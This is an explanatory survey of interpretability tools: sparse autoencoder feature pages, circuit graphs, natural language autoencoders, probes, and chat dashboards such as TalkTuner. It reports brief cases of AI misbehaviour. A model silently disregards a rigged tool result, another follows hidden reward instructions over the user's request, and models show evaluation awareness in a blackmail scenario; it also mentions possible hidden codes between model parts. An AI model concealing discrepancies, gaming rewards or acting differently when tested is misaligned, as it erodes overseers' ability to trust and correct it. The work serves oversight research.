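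The *output words* are those that the feature makes more or less likely. The software finds them by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into scores for the vocabulary. For the layer 8 feature, "liness" scores highest at 1.12, followed by "ashore" (0.94), "robe" (0.91) and "cleaner" (0.90). "se", "clean" and "slate" score slightly lower. Several of these can follow "clean", as in cleanliness, cleanse and clean slate. "yip" (-0.78) and "PsyNetMessage" (-0.70) score lowest and have no obvious connection with cleaning.

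This calculation treats the feature as if the model added it directly to the final vector, but four more layers process the residual stream after this point, or ten for the layer 2 feature. The output words are therefore a better guide for features near the end of a model.

The layer 8 page also shows that none of the 768 entries in the residual stream vector accounts for more than 0.5% of this feature's direction, so nobody would have found the feature by inspecting the entries one at a time.

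The *label* usually comes from a language model that is given the top examples. GPT-4o mini labelled the layer 2 feature. According to Neuronpedia, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled a feature in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 "clean and prepared processing". It's hard to say what text that label would rule out.

Researchers score a label by giving it to another language model, which uses it to predict the unit's activations on new text. Automatic labels can match human ones on such measures. In a database covering all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, automatic labels averaged 0.61, while human-written labels for some of the neurons averaged 0.55. That comparison doesn't establish that either set is good enough for a reviewer to rely on.

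### The same features on a reader's own text

To show a feature live, the software runs the model on the user's text, takes the activations at the right layer and applies the first formula above. This adds little computation per token. Kerrigan and colleagues' tool, SAEfarer, lets users enter their own text and see a coloured line under each token that activates the feature. Neuronpedia offers a similar test for models that generate text.

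Kerrigan and colleagues asked five doctoral students in machine-learning interpretability to explore the news classifier for half an hour each. The students generally liked the tool, but some had trouble reproducing a feature's behaviour. When a user copies a snippet from the top examples into the box, the activations may not match the ones shown, because the activation on a token depends on the rest of the article, which the snippet leaves out. A reader who sees only the snippet can therefore attribute an activation to the wrong words.

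Most of the students also wanted to see all the features that were active on a given text, whereas SAEfarer shows one feature at a time. Its table helps users choose which features to inspect. For example, it can rank features by how often the classifier labels an article "Business" when the correct topic is "Sci/Tech". A high-ranking feature tends to be active when the error occurs but does not necessarily cause it. The pilot collected the students' opinions but did not measure whether their conclusions about the classifier were right.

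### Circuit graphs and lenses

A *circuit graph*, or attribution graph, describes many units on one text, whereas a feature page describes one unit across many texts. The graph's nodes are active features, and its arrows are gradient-based estimates of how much one feature contributed to another or to the output.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses such a graph to investigate a strange answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A user had asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. In the graph, features the researchers labelled "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, before the tool ran. When the model wrote its answer,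 it attended to both results, but more strongly to the one it had already computed.

This account depends much on its labels being correct. If the "ends with 91" features responded to something else, the arrows would be the same but the explanation would be wrong. Like gradient heat maps, the arrows can also understate a large contribution.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through MLP neurons instead of sparse autoencoder features. It finds that neurons are as sparse a basis as those features, so a graph doesn't need more neurons than features to describe a computation. Using neurons avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error, but the neurons still need labels.

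A *lens* expresses activations in the model's own vocabulary, so nobody has to write labels. The *logit lens* takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the matrix that the model normally uses after its last layer. The display shows the highest-scoring words, as if the model had stopped at that layer. This method skips the remaining layers, a weakness it shares with the output words on a feature page.

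Gurnee and colleagues introduced the *Jacobian lens* in July 2026, in work that Neuronpedia lists as "Revealing a Global Workspace in Language Models". A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. It gives how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly, so it can account for layers that the logit lens skips. Because derivatives describe small changes, a large change to an activation may have a different effect.

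### Turning an activation into a sentence

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges that trained researchers have to interpret feature pages and circuit graphs carefully. It presents natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, as a method that "does speak for itself".

The system that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed has two parts, each a language model that starts as a copy of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor*, which keeps only the earlier layers of the copy, turns the text back into an activation. Each round of training goes as follows:

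1. Run the original model on some text and take the activation h at one token, from a middle-to-late layer.
2. Insert h into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, in place of a word's vector, and let the verbalizer write an explanation z.
3. Give z, without h or the original text, to the reconstructor, which produces its estimate AR(z).
4. Compute the squared error ‖h − AR(z)‖².
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that lead to small errors.

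Copies of the model cannot do this at first. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had told to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. A further penalty during reinforcement learning keeps the explanations readable.

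The measure of success is the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is always exactly right. This share was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even the best explanations leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained.

The training rewards an explanation if the activation can be reconstructed from it, whether or not the explanation is true. A private code shared by the two parts would earn the same reward as plain English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

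#### Do the explanations describe something real?

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When the added vector was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

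This is better evidence than a plausible explanation alone, because the edit changed the output in the predicted direction. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply have made that word more likely.

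A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions indicated a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, and steering the model with the difference, made odd answers much more common. Neither word is a number, so the edit could not have promoted the answers directly. However, the model's behaviour in this set-up depended strongly on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

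The explanations also led to a discovery that the researchers could check against the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. This suggested a fault in the training data, and the researchers later found prompts there that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

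#### Invented details

Explanations from natural language autoencoders also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran theirs on ordinary text, then used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract the checkable claims from each explanation and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage did not mention.

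These errors are consistent with the training method, since a false detail from the right subject can still help the reconstructor find roughly the right vector. When the researchers deleted individual claims, the reconstruction worsened most for true claims, less for false but related ones, and least for unrelated ones. These differences held on average but were too noisy to identify which claims in a particular explanation were false. A substantial share of claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training, so more training is not an obvious fix.

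Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which were more often true. This is harder when a display shows the explanation for only one token at a time, because readers have to compare several explanations before believing any of them.

Their error analysis covers only claims about the text, which a reader can check. Reviewers are most interested in claims about what the model "believes" or "plans", and they have no text to check those against. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. A probe is much less able to do this because it only multiplies and adds.

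To test one such claim, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked in the explanations for signs that the model had recognised a safety test or benchmark. They sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 explanations mentioned a test. Only two ordinary coding sessions (4%) counted, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 where the model never mentioned a test in its answer. The rate generally fell when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, as it should if the measurement tracks something real.

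The percentages still don't measure how sure the model is. The rule for counting a transcript is arbitrary, since it requires suspicion in the explanation for only one of 50 tokens. In one blackmail scenario, suspicion of a test appeared less often in the explanations than in the model's written answers. This is partly because 50 tokens cover little of a long answer, but the suspicion was missing even from the explanations for tokens next to where the model wrote it. Readers therefore can't rule out suspicion just because the explanations don't show it.

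The computation they require also limits their use as live displays. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to explain, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. They and other researchers at Anthropic have mainly used the method in audits, where someone can choose which tokens to examine.

### Testing the labels

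A simple way to test a label is to check it on text from a different source. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) did this for individual neurons. The sentences that most activated a given neuron appeared to share a clear, simple concept, but when the sentences came from another collection of text, the same neuron seemed to represent a different concept. Directions that combined several neurons had the same problem, so replacing neurons with features does not automatically solve it.

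"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion that a neuron has one simple meaning partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the text collections used, each of which contains only a narrow slice of possible English. If a neuron responds to a complicated property, its top examples from an encyclopedia may all be about sport, while those from a set of novels may all be about arguments. The top examples on a feature page have the same weakness when they all come from one collection of web pages. The paper used static lists of examples, but any label, including one on a live display, can be tested by checking whether it also fits the top examples from a different collection.

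Researchers can also study an image classifier without a collection of images, by making a *feature visualisation*. They start from noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase one unit's activation, which produces a synthetic picture of what the unit supposedly detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues (2023) built networks that made this method show an arbitrary picture, unrelated to how the unit behaved on photographs. This works because the network can process synthetic pictures differently from natural ones.

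Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary, unmanipulated networks also process the synthetic pictures very differently from photographs. A visualisation may therefore accurately show what activates a unit most and still reveal little about what the unit does on normal input. Their evidence concerns static pictures for image classifiers, not text labels for language models.

#### Features that stay silent

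Both of those tests concern what activates a unit. Tian and colleagues asked whether a feature with a clear meaning also activates every time it should. The examples shown for a feature labelled "harmful requests" might all be harmful requests, but the feature could still miss most of the harmful requests that users send. People watching a live display need to know this, because they will take a blank screen to mean that there are no harmful requests.

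Tian and colleagues gave 15 snippets that activated a feature to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it to write 10 new texts of the same kind. They then counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They did not give the model the feature's label. In early trials, adding the automatic label had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

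They applied the test to features from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features with very high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) responded to at most a fifth.

To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 that had failed to activate a feature with genuine examples and unrelated texts, and asked people to judge them blind. The judges found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones. They judged only one of the 62 unrelated. In most cases, then, the feature had failed to activate on text that people thought should activate it.

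The true share of unreliable features could be higher than 6%. Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the features they sampled from this autoencoder because they were rare or stopped responding when the researchers shortened the surrounding text. They suspect that these exclusions favoured simpler features. They also found that features tended to be less reliable in larger autoencoders, although these are attractive because their features represent more specific concepts.

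One known cause of missed text is *feature absorption*. An autoencoder with features for both "math" and "algebra" can reduce the penalty on active features by using only "algebra" for a passage about algebra. The "math" feature then stays at zero. A reviewer who watches only the "math" feature would miss the passage, and nothing on the screen would show that the "algebra" feature had activated instead.

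### How far has confidence in sparse autoencoders fallen?

By 2025, many researchers had become sceptical of sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons. Different teams got different features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to unrelated text. Features also generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

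*Methodological disaster zone* also cites results on AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders performed worse than simple baselines. People who build displays share some of these doubts. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) question whether showing every feature at once is meaningful when many are polysemantic or low-quality. Their viewer starts from a chosen list of concepts instead, and they admit that it depends heavily on the quality of the automatic labels.

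Another reason for caution comes from a test that, like the sanity checks on heat maps, uses networks that have learned nothing. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random parameters and compared the results with those from trained transformers. Some features from the trained transformers clearly reflected learning, but the usual summary scores were often too crude to show whether an autoencoder had found complex concepts that the model had learned.

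The poor results of sparse autoencoders against simple baselines matter most for displays that track one known property. A probe trained on examples of sycophancy, for instance, may measure it better than a sparse autoencoder does. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for, which is why some researchers continue to develop them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called them valuable and presented preliminary work on a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

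### The case for reading neurons directly

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. He published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* notes that he had helped spread the view he now disputes. A project he launched at OpenAI in 2023 to label neurons automatically could interpret only a tiny fraction of them.

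His main example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cats and cars. He now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars share. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The V-shape explanation is more convincing than a new label that only fits the old examples, because it also predicts which other pictures should leave the neuron inactive.

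Cammarata replaces superposition with what he calls *recursive generalization*. On this view, a neuron starts with one pattern and branches out to related ones. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes two examples from Cammarata's essay. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", some Bengali text, and apparently random characters in web addresses. When Cammarata translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

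He supports this with counts from two language models. The 2023 project interpreted 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. With help from modern AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, he counted "poles", the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

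With a sample of 500, chance could shift the 70% by only about four percentage points either way. The definition of a single meaning is a greater source of uncertainty. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one meaning with an offshoot, the share of single-meaning neurons will be higher than under a stricter rule. For the same reason, thezvi warns against treating 1.7% and 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The two figures also come from different models.

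Cammarata's result is partly compatible with the evidence for sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues found that features were easier to interpret than neurons in a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Cammarata argues that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, so the comparison may not hold in those models. Arora and colleagues' finding also makes neurons look more usable, but it concerns how many neurons a computation involves, not how well people can label them.

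His labels still need the tests that researchers have applied to others. He says one neuron tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Researchers could write new passages about successful bargains, as Tian and colleagues did for features, and count how many activate the neuron. They could also look for its top examples in several collections of text, to rule out the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. Until the companion paper appears, nobody outside Goodfire can judge how the labels would do on these tests.

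Nanda also objects that accurate labels would not show what neurons do in combination. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Even if a dashboard labeled both neurons correctly, a reviewer would see only "pointed objects" and "socks".

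## How do live readings in a chat window work?

To build a dashboard that sits beside a chat, designers first pick a property, such as the user's age or the model's sycophancy. They then collect text with and without that property and look for a direction in the activations that separates the two. With displays of neurons and features, people instead start from a unit and guess its meaning afterwards. Picking the property first means nobody has to guess a label, but whether the reading measures that property depends on the text the designers collected.

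TalkTuner, a 2024 prototype from Viégas and Wattenberg's laboratory, displays a chatbot's model of its user. Two later systems display traits of the chatbot itself. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) scores the instructions a person writes to create a custom chatbot. Its successor, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (same authors, 2026), computes new scores after every user message. All three systems need access to the activations, so they run on open-weight models from Meta that are small by 2026 standards: a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 2023 in TalkTuner, and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters in the others.

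### How TalkTuner estimates who is typing

TalkTuner shows the user's presumed age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Training probes for these attributes requires conversations with users whose attributes are known, and TalkTuner's designers found no suitable public collection. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* describes the 13,900 synthetic conversations they used instead, in which GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 wrote both sides. The instructions named an attribute of the imaginary user and asked for a conversation that reflected it. GPT-4's guesses from the text then matched the assigned attributes in 88% of conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could not judge education reliably.

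The designers divided the four attributes into 12 categories and trained a separate probe for each. The "older adult" probe, for example, learned to tell users over 64 from all other users. A probe computes

p = σ(x·θ)

where x is a residual stream vector with 5,120 entries, θ is the list of weights the probe has learned, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If x·θ is 0, the dashboard shows 50%. If it is 1, the dashboard shows 73%, and if it is 2, 88%. A user could therefore get 88% for "adult" and 73% for "older adult", because each probe answers its own yes-or-no question and the percentages need not sum to 100. They express the probe's confidence, which may differ from the chatbot's.

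To obtain x, the software adds an unfinished chatbot message, "I think the age of this user is", after the user's latest message and takes the activations at the last token of the added text. This makes the age easier to read. The bar therefore reflects the model's activations when it is about to state the user's age, but the model writes its actual answer without the added text.

The designers held back a fifth of the conversations from training. On these, the best probes identified the user's age correctly 98% of the time, gender 94%, education 96% and socioeconomic status 97%. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the probes detect more than the raw words. When asked directly, the chatbot declined to guess the user's gender in 88% of conversations and named the right one in only 10%. In one such case, the logit lens showed the correct gender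 in the middle layers before the last two layers overrode it. This fits Viégas and Wattenberg's suggestion that a chatbot may contain information it does not express.

Real users are probably harder to classify than imaginary ones written to display an attribute. Chen and colleagues tested the gender probe, without retraining it, on five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for men and for women, was 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In their study with 19 people, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns.

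### Why the best readers were not the best controls

Since even an accurate probe may read information that the chatbot never uses, Chen and colleagues changed the activations and checked whether the answers changed too. They added a probe's direction v to the residual stream in ten layers, with a strength N:

x′ = x + N·v

For each attribute, the researchers asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, for instance once steered towards "female" and once towards "male", and GPT-4 had to match the answers to the users. Random guessing would be right half the time.

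The test compared two sets of probes. The *reading probes* produce the readings shown in the bars. The *control probes* were trained on the same conversations, but using activations from the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot responds.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading probes | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy of control probes | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
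| Steering success with reading probes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Steering success with control probes | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Both sets steered the answers far more often than chance, so the directions behind the bars can affect what the chatbot writes. Some effects were unexpected. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

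The control probes steered better for every attribute, although for socioeconomic status the difference was only one question out of 30. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the control probes learned from moments when the chatbot was handling many different requests, while the reading probes learned from the single task of naming an attribute.

They also offer a geometric explanation. Suppose activations have two entries, which average (0, 0) for younger users and (4, 1) for older ones. Within each group, the first entry varies widely and the second hardly at all, so a good classifier will rely almost entirely on the second. But moving an average younger user's activations four units along the second entry takes them to (0, 4), far from any real conversation. Moving them along the line between the two averages takes them to (4, 1), in the middle of the older group. In a plot of TalkTuner's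 activations for age, the reading probe's direction similarly led out of the normal range, while the control probe's did not.

The control probes were worse at reading, especially on the Reddit comments, where their balanced accuracy was only 0.70. TalkTuner therefore uses reading probes for the bars and control probes when the user changes a setting, so the bar and the control beside it use different directions. The steering test shows that a strong enough push along a direction changes an answer, but the activity measured by the on-screen reading may still have had little influence on the answer next to it.

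### A trait vector is a difference between averages

Karny and colleagues do not train classifiers. They use the line between two averages, as in the second move of the example. The 2025 system obtains its vector for empathy in five steps:

1. Claude Haiku 3.5 writes five pairs of *system prompts*, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. One prompt in each pair asks for empathy and the other for detachment.
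2. The same model writes 40 questions about situations, such as a close friend losing their job.
3. Llama answers every question under every prompt, which gives 400 answers, and the software stores the activations.
4. GPT-4.1 mini rates the empathy of each answer from 0 to 100. The software keeps answers to the empathetic prompts if they score above 50, and answers to the detached prompts if they score below 50.
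5. The software averages the activations over all tokens and answers in each group, then subtracts one average from the other.

The result is the trait vector:

v = mean(a | empathetic) − mean(a | detached)

The 2026 system uses the same method with a newer Claude model and a larger Llama model. Its first vectors for toxicity and sycophancy did poorly in validation, partly because Llama refused many of the requests and partly because the rating model rated answers incorrectly. Karny and colleagues solved this by generating five times as many answers and using a stronger rating model.

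To score a new activation vector a, both systems calculate how far it extends along v, measured in lengths of v:

s = a·v/‖v‖²

For v = (3, 4), the length ‖v‖ is 5 and its square is 25. If a = (6, 2), the dot product a·v is 6 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 26, so the score is 26/25 = 1.04. This means a extends slightly further in the direction of v than v itself does.

The 2025 system takes a reading from the last token of the system prompt, before the conversation begins. Its display changes when the user rewrites the prompt but stays fixed during the conversation, so it is a forecast rather than a live display. The 2026 system takes a reading from the last token of each user message. The score is ready before the reply begins and reflects the whole conversation up to that point. If the model's behaviour changes mid-reply, the display can show this only after the user's next message.

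A score of zero may not be neutral. Suppose the empathetic answers averaged (6, 5) and the detached ones (3, 1). The difference is again (3, 4), but the two averages score 1.52 and 0.52. A display that labels every positive score "empathetic", as both systems do, would give that label to the average detached answer. The score of 1.04 from the earlier example would fall almost exactly halfway between the two averages. Subtracting the midpoint from each score would correct this, but the formula doesn't include that step.

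### From a score to the length of a bar

Raw scores also have different ranges for different traits, so both systems divide them by an extreme value found in advance. If the highest empathy score in the designers' trials was 2.08, a score of 1.04 produces a bar at 50%. If the highest was 1.3, the same score produces a bar at 80%. The percentage shows how close the reading is to the strongest one the designers elicited.

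To set the extremes for the 2025 system, Claude Haiku wrote prompts of one to five sentences that expressed each trait as strongly as possible. Shorter prompts gave more extreme scores than longer ones with equivalent content. If the maximum comes from a one-sentence prompt, anyone who writes a full paragraph will see shorter bars. Karny and colleagues suspect that longer prompts score less extremely because averaging over more tokens adds noise, but this doesn't explain the effect on a score that uses only the last token.

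The 2026 system gets each trait's maximum and minimum scores from simulated 12-turn conversations, in ten random orders, with a chatbot prompted to push the trait as far as possible in either direction. It divides positive scores by the maximum and negative scores by the minimum, then caps the result at 100%, so with a maximum of 1.3, scores of 1.3 and 2.6 both fill the bar. The two ends of a trait can have different scales. If the maximum is 2.08 and the minimum is −0.52, a raw score of 0.26 fills 12.5% of the "empathetic" bar, while −0.26 fills 50% of the "unempathetic" bar.

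### What the validation tested

For both systems, Karny and colleagues had a Claude model write system prompts that express a trait at a stated level, such as 3 out of 10. They then compared these levels with the scores using R², the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line fit on the levels accounts for.

In the 2025 system, R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It was 0.56 to 0.57 for encouragement and sycophancy, and only 0.34 for hallucination. A linear fit to the prompted level therefore left about two thirds of the variation in hallucination scores unexplained. Karny and colleagues note that hallucination is hard to produce on request. The chart draws all eight traits with the same crisp edges and exact percentages, and nothing on the screen indicates that the hallucination measurement is the weakest.

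The 2026 system drops hallucination and has an R² of at least 0.90 for each of its six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. The test used 100 prompts per trait instead of 25, with 20 questions for each prompt. Three people, including one of the authors, rated a sample of 60 prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended level by an average of about one point out of ten. The R² values may still be slightly too high, because Karny and colleagues chose the layer that fit best in this same test, and half the questions came from the set used to produce the vectors.

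These results show that scores rise with the strength of an instruction, a minimum requirement for a gauge. They don't show that the zero point or the length of the bars is right, because adding a constant to every score or doubling them all leaves R² unchanged. The three people rated the prompts, not the chatbot's replies, so the validation doesn't establish how strongly the replies expressed the trait. In real conversations, the worrying behaviour usually appears without an instruction that asks for it. A chatbot may become sycophantic because a user keeps repeating a mistaken opinion, and a direction that tracks requests for sycophancy might miss this. Karny and colleagues rely on earlier research for evidence that such directions influence behaviour.

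They did run a second test that comes closer to a real conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote user messages intended to bring out one end of a trait, and the software recorded how much each message moved the score on the scale from −1 to 1. The test used an ordinary assistant and a chatbot willing to play any character. Four of the six traits show the range of results:

| Aim of the message | Change for the assistant | Change for the role-playing chatbot |
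|---|---|---|
| Empathetic / unempathetic | +0.66 / −0.12 | +0.69 / −0.06 |
| Romantic / platonic | +0.37 / −0.01 | +0.29 / −0.10 |
| Toxic / respectful | +0.24 / −0.28 | +0.26 / −0.27 |
| Sycophantic / honest | +0.06 / −0.23 | +0.14 / −0.14 |

Every average moved in the intended direction, but messages designed to make the assistant sycophantic barely changed its sycophancy score. The assistant may have resisted them, or the gauge may be insensitive. Independent ratings of the replies could have shown which was true.

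Such ratings would also help explain one conversation from the user study. The participant described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic", and its replies did read as supportive, but the empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues treat the score as the reference and count this as a large error by the participant, but a misplaced zero point on the scale would also produce this disagreement.

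### How the readings appear on the screen

TalkTuner's dashboard is a column to the left of the chat, with a confidence bar from 0 to 100% for each of four attributes. All of them start as "unknown". To avoid overwhelming people, the dashboard shows only the most likely category for each attribute until the user opens a menu. Arrows on each bar let the user pin a category at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. A pinned bar shows the user's setting, not what the chatbot has inferred.

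Both of Karny and colleagues' systems use a *sunburst*, a circular chart with two rings. The inner ring groups the traits by colour: green for desirable, red for potentially harmful and grey for neutral. In the outer ring, each end of a trait has a wedge that extends further from the centre as the score rises. Hovering over a wedge shows a description and the percentage. Karny and colleagues preferred this to a bar chart because a list draws attention to the top items, and because the sunburst's jagged outline gives an impression of the whole personality at a glance. However, wedges widen towards the outside, so one that extends twice as far covers more than twice the area. The colours also build in a judgement, since "romantic" is red even for someone writing a love story with the chatbot.

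A single chart can't show how a score has changed, so the 2026 system adds a *drift panel* below the sunburst. It follows one trait at a time, with its opposite ends on the left and right. Each turn adds a dot below the previous one, so a steady drift appears as a slanting line and a sudden change as a jump. Clicking a dot brings back the sunburst from that turn and scrolls the chat to the message that preceded the reading.

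The system also highlights the trait that has changed most since the previous turn, using five cues. The panel switches to that trait, a line reading "Behavioral Swing" and the trait's name appears in the chat, and a gentle pulse marks the message, the dot and the wedge. These cues favour sudden changes. A trait that moves by 0.05 on each of ten turns shifts by 0.5 in total, but it may never be the trait that changes most on any one turn. Judging by the simulated messages, empathy will often set off the cues and sycophancy rarely will. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that comparing only two turns misses longer trends.

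### Readings for single words

A trait score gives one number per message, so it is little help in finding which date in an answer is made up. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score every token as the model writes it. The probes use TalkTuner's formula with a constant added and read a layer close to the end of the model. In an example from a legal text, yellow highlighting marks tokens that score above 0.4 and becomes stronger as the score rises.

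The probe was trained on long answers in which Claude 4 Sonnet had checked names, dates and citations by searching the web. Often only part of a phrase is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so training increasingly rewards the probe for giving a high score to at least one token in an invented phrase, rather than all of them.

On long answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the simple probe gave an invented item a higher score than a genuine one 87% of the time. A method that checks several sampled answers for inconsistency did so 71% of the time. A stronger version of the probe reached 90%, but it adds trainable parts to the model itself, so the display measures a modified version of the model.

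The best probes catch about 70% of invented items while wrongly flagging 10% of genuine ones. In an answer with 100 names and dates, 10 of them invented, the reader would see about 7 correct highlights and 9 false alarms. The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the checking procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. When an answer links real people to the wrong event, there is also no single invented item for the probes to find. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production use. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a linear probe is too simple for subtle cases and replaces it with a small neural network.

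The probes worked almost as well on text from a different model. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly detect general signs of factual accuracy. A highlight may therefore be a useful warning about a name, but it is weak evidence that the model "knew" it was inventing the name.

### Concepts built into the model

Guide Labs builds interpretable models instead of adding probes afterwards. Its *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the concept module, a part of the network that every prediction must pass through as concepts a person can name. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) present a chat window for such a model. The company opened this window to invited users in June 2026. A panel lists the most common concepts in the chat. Clicking part of the answer shows the concepts behind it, and another view shows the most similar passages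 in the training data. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept and compare the two answers.

In this design, the concepts on the screen lie on the path to the output, which removes one doubt about probes. The concepts' names can still be wrong or too broad. When the model described a computer scientist as a man, Plant and Guo suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", and the new description was gender-neutral. They infer that people can be more confident using the chatbot to support hiring. One rewritten description is little evidence for that, and the concept's name does not mention gender. They report no figures on how often the named concepts match the text or how reliably suppression works.

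## What happens when chat users see a model's internal state?

TalkTuner's designers showed 19 people a live dashboard of what a chatbot assumed about them, mainly to hear their reactions. *Neural Transparency* used a fixed chart of a chatbot's traits and measured how well 80 people judged those traits. The 2026 trial, with 246 people, also measured these judgements, tested whether a chart improves them, and compared live and fixed displays. In all three studies, the designers tested their own system.

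### TalkTuner: 19 people and a chatbot's assumptions

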